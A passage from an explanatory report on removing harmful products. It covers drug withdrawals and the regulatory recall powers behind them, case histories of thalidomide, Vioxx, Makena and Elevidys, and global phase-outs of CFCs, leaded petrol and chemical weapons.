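| Mooghali and colleagues: US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | 52 | 69% | 2 |
| Bouwman and colleagues: new EU medicines, 2011–2023 | 498 | Not counted | 1 |

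The 32% and 69% figures aren't comparable, because the two later US studies also counted ordinary label warnings. The withdrawal rates are easier to compare and range from zero to about 4%. They may rise, since many drugs in the newer cohorts have been on sale for only a few years.

The European figure may also be too low. Of the 498 medicines, 42 had left the market, but Bouwman and colleagues took the reasons from the companies' withdrawal letters, 41 of which cited commercial reasons. Companies and regulators don't always give the same reason for a withdrawal. When European authorities withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, its manufacturer said it had stopped selling the drug for commercial reasons.

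A low withdrawal rate has at least three possible explanations: trials may catch most of the dangerous drugs, warnings may control the remaining risks well enough, or regulators may leave drugs on sale that they should remove. The cohorts can't distinguish between these explanations because none has an independent measure of which drugs do more harm than good.

The French drug bulletin *Prescrire* makes judgements of that kind. *Canadian status of "not acceptable" drugs as evaluated by Prescrire* found that Canada had approved 70 of 99 uses of drugs that the bulletin had rated "not acceptable". The ratings are only one bulletin's opinion, and Canadian regulators evidently disagreed with them, but the finding suggests that withdrawals give a poor estimate of how many harmful drugs are in use.

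Counting withdrawals is also a poor way to compare the dangers of different types of drug. Bindel and Seifert found many anti-inflammatory painkillers among the removed drugs and relatively few cancer treatments. Cancer drugs are hardly safer, but patients with a fatal disease and few alternatives may reasonably accept a toxic drug. If a painkiller causes serious harm, even rarely, doctors can usually prescribe another.

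### Withdrawals on weak evidence

There is some direct evidence that withdrawing a drug reduces harm. Asthma deaths in New Zealand fell markedly after the inhaled drug fenoterol left the market. Cases of a severe muscle and blood disorder also fell after the United States withdrew the supplement L-tryptophan in 1989. These before-and-after comparisons can mislead if something else changed at the same time, and the statistical reviews contain no stronger evidence. Onakpoya and colleagues don't know how many patients the 462 products harmed, so they can't estimate how many a faster withdrawal would have spared.

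Most withdrawals rested on weak evidence even after the long delays, so the delays don't prove that regulators should have acted on the first report. For 71% of the 462 products, the best evidence available was anecdotal, usually doctors' reports of individual patients. That share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 drugs.

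Individual reports of suspected side effects are often not investigated further. The 2015 review cites a study that followed up 63 suspected side effects reported in five medical journals in 1997. Researchers had never examined 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported the suspected link in only three. Some of the rest were probably real, but a regulator who withdrew a drug after every such report would remove many useful drugs.

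A drug wrongly withdrawn can stay off the market for decades. The maker of doxylamine, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, stopped selling it in the United States in 1983 after lawsuits claimed that it caused birth defects. Later research disproved the link, but the treatment didn't return until 2013.

A false alarm does less damage if it leads to a temporary suspension instead of a permanent withdrawal. With the payoffs from the earlier worked example, a planner who can learn the truth during a one-period suspension should suspend use whenever the chance of harm is above one in four, even though the suspension will often turn out to have been unnecessary. Onakpoya and colleagues likewise recommend that regulators consider suspending a drug after a reported death while gathering more information. They would want several reports from separate sources before a permanent withdrawal.

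Regulators and companies have sometimes reversed a withdrawal quickly. The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab was withdrawn after patients died, then returned with safeguards because its benefits still seemed to outweigh its harms. In 2013 the leukaemia drug ponatinib was taken off the US market over life-threatening blood clots and returned after two months. Even a short interruption can hurt patients who have no other treatment, so suspending a drug is easiest to justify when doctors can readily replace it.

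## Case histories: thalidomide, rofecoxib, Makena and Elevidys

If the FDA suspends a drug and then reverses its decision, the maker can resume sales within weeks. Getting a harmful drug off the market can be harder, because the agency's legal powers are narrower than most patients probably assume and it usually relies on the maker to cooperate.

### What regulators can order

Recalling a faulty batch and withdrawing a drug's approval are separate legal processes. A batch recall deals with a manufacturing mistake, such as a contaminated vial or a wrong label. The drug remains approved, and the company can keep selling sound batches. If the drug itself is the problem, the regulator can withdraw its approval, which makes it illegal to sell even well-made batches.

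The FDA can withdraw an approval, but it can't order a recall of most drugs. If a firm refuses to recall a dangerous product, the agency can seize the stock or seek an injunction, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010). Firms usually comply to avoid this, though not always promptly. Early in 2017 the FDA contacted the maker of Hyland's homeopathic teething products, which contained inconsistent amounts of the poisonous plant belladonna. A month later the company had still not agreed to a recall, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then the FDA's senior drug official, later told Congress that the agency couldn't require a prompt recall of contaminated eye drops that had caused patients to lose their sight, and that patients were harmed in the meantime. Her testimony was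 quoted by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for domestic manufacturing.

Congress has made two exceptions. Since 2018, the health secretary has been able under the U.S. Code to order firms to stop distributing a controlled substance, such as an opioid, if it would probably cause serious harm or death. The firm can have a hearing within ten days. After that, the secretary can also order a recall, unless retrieving the drug would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. For vaccines, blood products and other biological products, the U.S. Code's *Regulation of biological products* requires the secretary to recall any quantity that presents an "imminent or substantial hazard". The *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the House in March 2026, would extend the controlled-substance power to all drugs.

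Withdrawing an approval takes longer. The FDA must notify the company and offer it a hearing, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*. The agency can act if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or if substantial evidence that it works is lacking. A health secretary who finds an imminent hazard to the public can suspend the approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Secretaries have hardly ever done this; the best-known example is the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The same regulation lets the FDA ask a company to give up its hearing and remove the drug voluntarily, and companies usually agree.

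European Union law gives regulators more direct powers. National authorities must ban the supply of a medicine and take it off the market if they find that it is harmful or ineffective, or that its risks outweigh its benefits. When a problem affects several countries, a safety committee at the European Medicines Agency reviews the evidence, and in urgent cases it has 60 days to make a recommendation. The European Commission can then impose a decision on every member state. A country can suspend the drug without waiting for the others if it thinks its patients are in danger.

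In either system, the maker and its customers do most of the physical work of a recall. The maker decides, with the regulator's advice, whether to retrieve stock from wholesalers only, from pharmacies as well, or from patients too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recall communications* requires the maker to promptly notify the businesses it supplied directly. Those businesses look for packs with the affected batch numbers, set them aside and warn their own customers.

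Batch tracing is weakest between the pharmacy and the patient. Pharmacists who count tablets from a large bottle into smaller ones often keep no record of which patient received which batch, so they may have to contact everyone who collected the drug over several months. Withdrawing a whole drug is simpler in this respect because nobody has to check batch numbers, but doctors then have to choose a replacement for their patients.

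Four well-known cases illustrate how these arrangements work and fail, though they can't show how often each failure happens.

### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957 and sold it without a prescription. Other companies sold it under dozens of brand names, and it eventually reached 46 countries. By the end of 1960 doctors had reported nerve damage in people who took it for long periods, but it stayed on sale.

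In mid-November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide of causing severe limb malformations in newborns. The company first proposed a warning on the packet. It withdrew the drug in Germany less than two weeks after Lenz's call, once a newspaper had published his suspicions, and the British distributor withdrew it within days.

The withdrawal was very fast compared with those that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, but it came four years after launch. Thalidomide damages an embryo between about the third and fifth week after conception, when many women don't yet know they are pregnant, and a single tablet may be enough. Withdrawal came too late for women who had already taken the drug, so affected babies were still being born in the summer of 1962. The usual estimate is that the drug harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy.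 Such births fell about eight months after the German withdrawal, which was strong evidence that Lenz had been right.

Other countries were slower to withdraw thalidomide. Canada allowed sales until March 1962, and according to the country's association of thalidomide survivors, some pharmacies still had the drug in mid-May. In Japan, the manufacturer stopped shipments in May but did not begin recalling existing stock until September.

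The United States avoided most of the disaster because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked the American distributor for better safety data instead of approving its application. But the distributor had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for loosely organised trials, and in August 1962 President Kennedy had to ask women to check their medicine cabinets for the drug.

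Thalidomide returned to medical use after Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, found in the mid-1960s that it relieved a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it for that use in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006. In the United States, only registered doctors and pharmacies can supply it, and only to registered patients. Women who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and patients can collect at most four weeks' supply at a time. If Grünenthal's customers had kept similar records of who received the drug, they could have traced most of the remaining tablets in 1961.

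Such controls depend heavily on how well people apply them. *Thalidomide, a current teratogen in South America* (Castilla et al., 1996) described 34 affected children born after 1965, mostly in areas where leprosy was common. But permanently withdrawing the drug would have deprived patients with two serious diseases of a treatment that helps them.

### Rofecoxib

Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, mainly to people with arthritis. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as naproxen and ibuprofen, block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach lining. Rofecoxib had little effect on that enzyme, so Merck hoped it would cause fewer ulcers and less bleeding. The FDA approved it in May 1999.

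Merck's VIGOR trial randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen, for a median of nine months. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier et al., 2000) reported that rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach and gut problems. But 0.4% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

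VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which had some basis because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. However, the full count was 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. If rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about four-fifths of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Chance could have exaggerated the difference, since the naproxen group had only four heart attacks.

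The published article reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib. In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* complained that it had left out three others, which at least two of its authors had known about months before publication. The authors replied that those three had occurred after a cut-off date chosen in advance.

The FDA and Merck added the heart findings to the drug's label in April 2002, but sales continued until a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the risk. In that trial, APPROVe, Merck gave 2,586 people either rofecoxib or a placebo to test whether the drug could prevent colon polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler, Quan and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 people in the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 in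 the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, or roughly one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year.

The trial's safety monitors advised stopping it in September 2004. Within about a week, on 30 September, Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide and offered refunds for unused tablets. The FDA had not ordered the withdrawal, and the drug had brought in about $2.5 billion the year before.

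David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They combined the increased risks from the trials with background rates of heart disease and the number of prescriptions, about 107 million. Their estimate depends on how closely ordinary users resembled the people in the trials, but a cruder calculation gives a figure of the same order of magnitude. If each prescription lasted a month, Americans took the drug for about 9 million patient-years, and the extra risk in APPROVe would imply about 64,000 additional events.

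Whether Merck should have acted sooner is still disputed. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2004) pooled the trials and found that by the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those in the comparison groups. It concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier. But many of those heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the question about naproxen remained. In a 2001 analysis that Merck supported, Konstam and colleagues found no extra risk from rofecoxib compared with a placebo.

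Ross, Madigan, Hill and colleagues (2009) avoided the naproxen problem in *Pooled Analysis of Rofecoxib Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial Data* by using only trials with a placebo group. By June 2001, these trials showed a 35% higher risk of clotting events or death with rofecoxib, a result of borderline statistical significance. By April 2002, the increase was 39% and the statistical evidence was stronger. Several of these researchers had been paid to consult for people suing Merck, and they obtained much of the data through the lawsuits.

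This evidence makes a good case for a strong warning and a dedicated heart-safety trial by 2001. It arguably justified a suspension too, since most patients could have taken another painkiller. But it was not proof, and outside researchers could not have done Ross and colleagues' analysis at the time because they lacked the data.

### Makena

Unlike Merck, Makena's maker did not withdraw its drug when a trial produced unfavorable results. Makena was a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial of 463 women, just over a third of those given the hormone delivered before 37 weeks, compared with more than half of those given a placebo. In 2011 the FDA gave Makena accelerated approval, on condition that the company run another trial to confirm the benefit.

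The confirmatory trial, which involved 1,708 women, took until 2019. Of those on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo, and babies in the Makena group were no healthier. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020. As The Hospitalist reported, the company then requested the hearing it was entitled to, which was held in October 2022.

Covis, which by then owned Makena, argued that the second trial had mostly recruited lower-risk women outside the United States, and that the drug might still work for high-risk women like those in the first trial. Differences between patients can hide a real benefit, but the FDA's advisers thought this explanation too weak to keep the drug on sale and voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. Both sides could then submit more written arguments until March 2023, according to the FDA's report on the hearing.

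On 6 April 2023 the FDA withdrew its approval of the pre-term birth drug Makena and eight generic versions (FDA, 2023), two and a half years after first proposing to do so (Craven, 2023). Makena had been on sale for twelve years, including four after the trial meant to confirm its benefit had failed to do so.

Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before formally forced a company to remove a drug approved on promising early data. Other companies had withdrawn their drugs once the agency made its intentions clear. A company that contests the decision can therefore gain years of sales, even if it eventually loses.

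Makena's known side effects, which included blood clots and depression, were much less dramatic than thalidomide's, but FDA staff concluded that women shouldn't run any such risk for a drug with no confirmed benefit. Doctors and patients who wanted to keep it could point out that they had no alternative. In its statement on the decision, Covis (2023) described Makena as the only approved treatment of its kind and said a limited supply had already been distributed. The decision ended lawful distribution between states but did not by itself retrieve those vials.

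Part of the delay came from American procedure. European regulators took only about thirteen months, from May 2023 to June 2024, to review medicines with the same active ingredient and agree to suspend them, though they could use the American evidence. Congress gave the FDA a faster way to remove drugs with accelerated approval in December 2022, when Makena's case was almost over.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which muscles waste away because the body can't make a working version of the protein dystrophin. It uses a virus to carry a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin into the patient's muscle cells. Patients receive a single dose into a vein, which can't be removed afterwards. The FDA gave the American company Sarepta Therapeutics accelerated approval for Elevidys in June 2023. A year later, it gave the therapy traditional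 approval for patients aged four and over who could still walk.

In March 2025 a boy died of liver failure after treatment with Sarepta's Elevidys, and another patient died by June. Neither could walk, and in June Sarepta stopped shipping the therapy for such patients. The FDA then learned of a third death, in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy. The agency connected the cases because both products used the same type of virus, and immune reactions to such viruses are thought to be a major cause of liver damage, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *Sarepta voluntarily halts Elevidys shipments in US after FDA request*.

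On 18 July the FDA halted trials of the related therapies and asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, telling families in its *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025) that it would keep supplying patients who could walk. Three days later it announced a pause in all U.S. shipments, starting at the end of the following day.

The FDA had stronger options than a request. The secretary's recall power probably covers Elevidys because it is a biological product, and the agency can also suspend such a product's licence if it finds a danger to health. The FDA would then have had to defend that finding, and Sarepta could have replied that both Elevidys patients who died had been unable to walk and that it had already stopped supplying that group.

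Later events partly supported Sarepta. Investigators concluded that another death, of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, was unrelated to the therapy. By 30 July Sarepta had resumed shipments for patients who could walk, on the FDA's recommendation, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). But nobody knew this on 18 July. A dose given that week would have been permanent, while a pause of a week or two does little harm when a disease progresses over years.

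In November 2025 the FDA added a boxed warning about liver failure to Elevidys and restricted its approval to patients who can walk. BioSpace's *Sarepta's DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* describes company results suggesting that treated patients lost movement more slowly, but Sarepta compared them with patients outside the trial because the trial's placebo group had since received the therapy. Elevidys remains on sale, and Sarepta (2026) reported $102 million in revenue from it for the first quarter of 2026. The company is testing whether an additional immune-suppressing drug can make the therapy safe enough for patients who can't walk.

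Stopping shipments protected only people who had not yet received Elevidys. Doctors can monitor treated patients' livers and try to suppress a dangerous immune reaction, but neither measure removes the therapy from the body.

### What makes a drug recallable

A drug is easiest to withdraw when it has an identifiable maker who must pay for the damage, a traceable supply chain, doses that get used up, and substitutes for patients. The four drugs met these conditions to different degrees.

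| | Known maker with liability | Controlled supply chain | Product used up | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | In part | No | Yes | Yes, as a sedative |
| Rofecoxib | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makena | Known maker, little liability | Yes | Yes | No approved one |
| Elevidys | Yes | Yes | No | No equivalent in 2025 |

Rofecoxib met all four conditions, and it disappeared from pharmacies almost as soon as Merck decided to withdraw it. Yet it had stayed on sale for nearly four years after the VIGOR trial. The conditions make a withdrawal quick once someone decides on it, but they don't guarantee an early decision.

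Liability can even delay the decision to withdraw a drug. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over Vioxx. The prospect of such claims gives a company a strong reason to stop selling a drug it knows is dangerous, but also a reason to dispute the early evidence, because an admission could help the people suing it. Liability put much less pressure on Makena's maker. A woman who gave birth early after taking an ineffective drug would struggle to show that the drug had harmed her, since she might well have given birth early anyway.

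Thalidomide's supply chain made it the hardest of the four drugs to withdraw. Patients in West Germany could buy it without a prescription, American doctors handed out samples, and a warning about one brand might mean nothing to someone who knew the drug by another name. Hospitals, by contrast, give Elevidys under supervision to patients whose names they know, so Sarepta could stop supply within a day of deciding to, and doctors know whom to monitor.

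Ending the supply of ordinary tablets eventually achieves much of what a recall would, because patients finish what they have or throw it away. A packet of Vioxx that the recall missed could harm someone for a few weeks. A dose of Elevidys is meant to work for years, so stopping shipments doesn't reduce the number of people carrying the product.

A drug's maker also gains allies when the drug has no substitute. Few people campaigned for thalidomide as a sedative, because doctors could prescribe others. A regulator who stops Elevidys has nothing comparable to offer a boy who is losing the ability to walk, so his family may well side with the company.

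## Worldwide phase-outs: CFCs, leaded petrol and chemical weapons

Sarepta could end American shipments of Elevidys within a day because it controlled the supply. Nobody has such control over a product made in many countries and used almost everywhere. Governments have to agree to phase it out, or copy each other's bans, and sustain the effort for decades.

They have come close to finishing with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer), leaded petrol and chemical weapons.

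| | Harm first argued | Binding action | Near-completion | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2010, for uses that release the gas | Chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | National rules, mostly from the 1970s | 2021, for road vehicles | Lead in people's blood |
| Chemical weapons | 1899 | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force from 1997 | 2023, for declared stockpiles | Tonnes destroyed under inspection |

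Each completion date covers only part of the problem. Factories still make some ozone-depleting substances as chemical ingredients, small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and inspectors can't destroy a weapon that a government has hidden.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs became popular in refrigerators, spray cans and foam largely because they are stable, non-flammable and not poisonous to people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability was dangerous because the gases would last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a modest amount of gas could thin the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO,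 2025).

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed for years the theory that they damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but world production was rising again by the mid-1980s. In 1985 British scientists reported a steep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole. Measurements from aircraft confirmed the link soon afterwards.

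The original treaty was fairly weak. Richer countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and poorer ones had longer. Governments then tightened the limits as the evidence and the substitutes improved. Richer countries had to end almost all production by 1996, and the ban on uses that release the gases has applied worldwide since 2010. Collingridge would probably have approved of how easily the limits could be revised.

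Substitutes made tighter limits on CFCs affordable. DuPont backed international limits in 1986. By 1988 it expected to sell the replacements, and it promised that year to stop making CFCs. Manufacturers moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments therefore agreed to phase down HFCs too, in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

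Poorer countries had less reason to join the treaty, because they were being asked to give up cheap refrigeration to address a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 governments set up the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for the change. According to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, an executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies, the World Bank and individual governments carry out the projects. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, reports that members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027–2029, about half of it carried over from earlier years. The treaty also restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join risked losing its supply anyway.

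### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) found that levels of the controlled substances were still falling. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

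The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. It says the hole would have been at least a million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals were still as high as in 2000. Those levels are the better measure of progress, and over Antarctica they have fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared.

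Scientists can also use atmospheric chemistry to estimate what would have happened without a phase-out, which historians of most other technologies can't do. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell says that emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by the middle of this century. Some countries would probably have cut their emissions without a treaty, so not all of the difference is due to the Montreal Protocol. But scattered national bans seem very unlikely to have achieved anything similar.

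### Illegal CFC-11 and legal leaks

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody seemed to be making CFC-11, a banned gas once common in insulating foam. *Recent Trends in Stratospheric Chlorine From Very Short-Lived Substances* summarises their evidence that emissions had probably increased since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists later used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators also found foam manufacturers using it. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

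Members of the treaty had ended the legal supply of CFC-11, but manufacturers still knew how to make it, and some did once it was cheaper than the alternatives. The damage was probably small because scientists noticed in time. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the extra gas had barely affected ozone by the time of the study. The larger worry was gas still trapped in new foam, since total production might have been about six times the increase in emissions. On that assumption, the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole would be delayed by about two years even if the producers wound down over ten years.

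It still took about six years to notice, and the monitoring stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Large parts of the world have few stations or none. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed building more in poorly covered regions, but they couldn't agree on how to run them or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

Lawful emissions may now be a bigger problem than cheating. Chemical plants can still make ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, which they convert into other chemicals. Governments left feedstock out of the limits because they expected plants to leak only about 0.5% of it and thought its use would decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical leak at 3.6% of production and shows that reported feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024.

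If plants go on leaking at that rate, Reimann and colleagues project that ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. They also project that feedstock and by-products would account for about three-quarters of the remaining emissions in 2050, weighted by damage to ozone. Part of the growth comes from carbon tetrachloride, which manufacturers use to make the newest refrigerants. These are the third generation of substitutes for CFCs and are meant to replace the second, HFCs.

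The treaty also never required a recall. CFCs remained in old refrigerators, air conditioners and building foam, and they escape as the equipment ages. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* lists these leaks among the reasons the expected recovery date for chlorine and bromine slipped from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. Changes in the scientists' modelling assumptions also explain some of the delay.

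### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol took nearly a century to remove, although doctors objected to it almost immediately. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol stations began selling the treated fuel in 1923. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the compound died of lead poisoning and dozens fell ill, and New York City banned the fuel. At a conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public.

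The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which spent several months comparing garage workers and drivers exposed to leaded petrol with others who weren't. It found no clear cases of poisoning and no good grounds for a ban, but it urged the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed in 1926, and scientists paid by the industry did most of the research for the next four decades. Like a short drug trial, the committee's study could easily miss harm that builds up over years.

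General Motors' engineers knew throughout that alcohol could replace lead to prevent knocking, but the company couldn't patent it. The carmakers' position eventually changed because of American pollution rules. To meet them, carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars in 1975. Lead ruins a converter, so they now needed unleaded petrol, and the government required large petrol stations to sell it.

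The government was also cutting the permitted lead content of petrol on health grounds. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely tracking the decline in leaded petrol. That finding helped to justify a further cut of about 90% in the permitted lead content in the mid-1980s. Less lead in food cans and paint also contributed to the long-run fall in blood levels.

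Countries phased out leaded petrol without a treaty banning it. Japan had largely eliminated it by the late 1980s, the United States banned it for road vehicles from 1996, and the European Union followed in 2000. A partnership led by the UN Environment Programme helped the remaining countries switch, and Algeria, the last to sell it for road use, stopped in July 2021.

Having few producers should have made the lead additive easy to phase out, but those that remained had more to gain from the last customers because their competitors had left. Innospec, the main remaining producer in the 2000s, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it.

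The UN Environment Programme estimates that the phase-out of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. That number depends on many assumptions about how low doses of lead affect health, so the measured fall in blood lead is stronger evidence. The phase-out didn't remove the lead that cars had already emitted, which doesn't break down and remains in soil beside busy roads. In 2021 researchers reported that up to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles still came from leaded petrol, more than twenty years after Britain's ban. Lead also stays for decades in the bones of people who breathed the fumes, and the harm it did to children's brains is permanent.

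### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are designed to harm people, so their harm was known from the start. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use shells designed to spread poisonous gas, but armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use again, but countries could still make and store it, and several built up large stockpiles.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1993, bans the production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. Each member has to declare its stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors check the declared weapons against the inventory, secure them, and watch while the owner burns or neutralises them. They also visit civilian chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection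 at short notice, though no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last weapon in July 2023. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a complete recall. It was slow, even though the owners had agreed to it. The treaty originally set a deadline of 2007, but the destruction was expensive and dangerous, and people living near the American depots objected to incinerators. The 72,000 tonnes exclude weapons that countries had dumped at sea or that Japan had abandoned in China during the Second World War.

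Verified destruction of a declared stockpile doesn't show that the declaration was complete. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin again in 2017, and the OPCW spent years pressing the government about gaps in its declaration. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme.

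Small quantities are even harder to find. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, somebody used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. An assassin needs only a few grams, which a laboratory can make without keeping a stockpile.

Some chemical weapons are also ordinary industrial products. Syrian forces dropped cylinders of chlorine on towns, according to OPCW investigators, but no government could destroy its chlorine because cities use it to treat drinking water. The convention therefore bans chlorine as a weapon and allows it for other purposes. Inspectors can count shells, but they can't tell from a stock of chlorine whether a government intends to use it as a weapon.

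Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states destroyed the tens of thousands of tonnes of agents that armies would need to use chemical weapons on the scale of the First World War. Egypt and North Korea never joined, and the knowledge needed to make these weapons is widely available, but preparing for large-scale chemical warfare in secret has become much harder.

### Conditions for a successful phase-out

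People who compare these cases usually point to a few shared conditions: few producers, a workable substitute, cheating that others can detect, and industries that gain from the change or lose little. But writers tend to pick these cases because they succeeded, so they can't tell whether failed phase-outs had the same features. Researchers who study drug withdrawals can follow every drug approved in a given decade, but nobody has a comparable list of every technology that governments have tried to remove.

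Asbestos is a useful comparison because many countries still use it, even though governments have known about its dangers for longer than those of CFCs. A British factory inspector described the harm in 1898. A government study in 1930 found scarring of the lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers examined, and by the 1960s researchers had linked the fibres to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. About 70 countries have since banned asbestos. World production peaked at nearly 5 million tonnes a year around 1980 and is still more than a million.

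| | Few producers | Substitute | Detectable cheating | Industry interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, by the late 1980s | Yes, after some years | In favour from about 1986 |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes, from the start | Yes, by testing fuel | Carmakers in favour from the 1970s, additive makers against |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, mostly states | Yes, other weapons | Large stockpiles, usually | Little to lose |
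| Asbestos | Yes | Yes, for most uses | Yes, for mines and building materials | Mining companies against |

Asbestos meets most of the conditions. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil mine nearly all of it, builders in much of the world manage without it, and an open-cast mine is hard to hide. Industry interests are the exception, because DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, but the owner of an asbestos mine can't use it to produce anything else.

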